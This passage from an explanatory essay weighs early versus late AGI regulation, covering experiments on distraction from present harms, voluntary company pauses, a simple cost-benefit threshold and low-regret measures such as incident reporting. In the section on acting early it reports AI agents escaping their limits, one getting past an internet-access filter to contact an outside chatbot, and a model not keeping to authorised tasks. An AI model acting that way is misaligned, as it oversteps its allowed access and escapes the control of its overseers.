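P is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction charge. Its P value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall. A rough calculation from the unadjusted figures suggests that the third result is consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points. The headlines about extinction did make participants more inclined to think AI could cause existential harm, but participants still rated immediate harms as more likely.

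This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about deepfakes or biased algorithms, but we can learn little from it about budgets or parliamentary time. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a funder can spend each pound only once. A committee that holds 20 hearings a year and devotes five to extinction has 15 left for everything else, however concerned its members remain. The experiments also didn't test the effects of years of such coverage. Hoes was suitably modest, telling the University of Zurich that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

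Concern about one danger can also lead politicians to spend more time on others. In a September 2026 discussion on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that public anger about data centres had merged with fears about uncontrolled agents into a single push for regulation. That is one observer's impression, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of AGI distracted from present harms. The case for delaying AGI laws is also no reason to delay laws on present harms. According to Jotwell, a legal review site, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

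### What acting early has meant in practice

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that pauses alone suffers all the losses from the delay, and rivals that continue development may cancel the benefit.

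After its agents escaped their limits, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The following month, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests development soon resumed.

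In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On ChinaTalk, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes a promise to pace it hard to check, but he still preferred pacing to a pause.

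ChinaTalk reported that President Trump dismissed the campaign as a conspiracy. Late that month, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

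The pressure has grown since October but has not led to comparable restraint. TheZvi described the newly elected Congress as worried about AI. Anthropic warned investors about accelerating progress but still went ahead with a share sale, which Salvaggio says aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

So far, people have mostly acted on the prospect of AGI through unenforceable promises and short, voluntary pauses by companies. These measures have caused small losses compared with the controls Narayanan and Kapoor fear. But they do consider the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk a worrying example of state power over AI, and they mention rumours of licensing.

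### Comparing the two mistakes

A government can act early when AGI is far off, or act late when AGI is near. Suppose a measure costs C if AGI is far off and brings a net benefit of B if AGI is near, and that p is the chance that AGI is near. Acting is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

p > C / (B + C)

The figures below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

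| Measure | C | B | Chance of near AGI needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious incidents | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| One company pauses for a month | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Governments ban advanced AI for decades | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The ban has the greatest benefit but needs the strongest evidence. People who agree that AGI has a 10–20% chance of arriving soon could therefore support reporting and reject the ban. Someone who thinks a ban would achieve more than the table assumes would accept it on weaker evidence.

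Supporters of early action often point out that society can reverse an unnecessary rule but not an extinction. This is largely right, although reversing a rule can take years. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Courts and later administrations rolled these restrictions back, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. By contrast, the country came to accept an expansion of FBI surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite. Kapoor and Narayanan, who use both examples, worry that each new technology would bring another permanent increase in government power.

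Some losses from delay are also irreversible. The ChinaTalk discussion includes cancer cures among the possible losses from an 18-month pause. If AI were going to prevent 100,000 deaths a year, an 18-month delay would result in 150,000 more deaths.

Slow adoption reduces the harm done by a short pause in training new models. If hospitals need ten years to make good use of a new model, they will still be learning to use existing ones when the pause ends, so an 18-month pause may delay benefits to patients by much less than 18 months. If adoption is the main bottleneck across the economy, a brief pause should do little economic harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to restrictions on who may use existing models, which slow adoption directly. A long pause would do more harm, because users would eventually be making full use of existing models and need better ones to make further gains.

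Waiting can also lead to harsher measures later. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may be forced into extraordinary actions that are more burdensome and less effective. *Radical Optionality* likewise describes how governments are tempted to delay because they are uncertain about AI, although delay has its own risks. A government that trains inspectors and collects evidence before a danger becomes clear will have milder options when it does.

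LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues for keeping such options open. It assumes that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution has a real possibility of arriving within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that governments will inevitably have to oversee it to some degree. Most of the forecasters in earlier sections could easily accept the first assumption, but someone who puts the chance of AGI within a decade at 1 in 10,000 can reject it.

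### What is worth doing in either case?

Incident reporting is useful even if AGI never arrives, because ordinary software and today's AI systems already cause harm. If companies had to promptly report breaches like those by Anthropic's models, others running similar tests would have some warning.

The European Union already has such a duty, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that key limitations in the law could leave incidents like the one at Hugging Face unreported unless regulators interpret it in light of its purpose. The law does allow European regulators to share what they learn with their American counterparts.

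Outside evaluation also helps in both cases. If AGI is far off, evaluators can stop governments from overreacting to a company's exaggerated claims, and if it is near, they can reveal dangers the company has missed. But evaluators need both real access and permission to publish, and at Anthropic, METR had much more access than permission to publish.

People who disagree about timelines already support much of this. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as areas of agreement, but in May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of them. When employees of AI companies asked governments to pace development, Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress replied with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list of measures they think governments would have little reason to regret.

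Such measures would not align an AGI, and incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. But a government can use them to judge when to do more, provided it has decided beforehand what evidence would persuade it. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favour extraordinary restrictions to state exactly where they would stop, and sceptics should have to be just as precise about what evidence would convince them to support restrictions.
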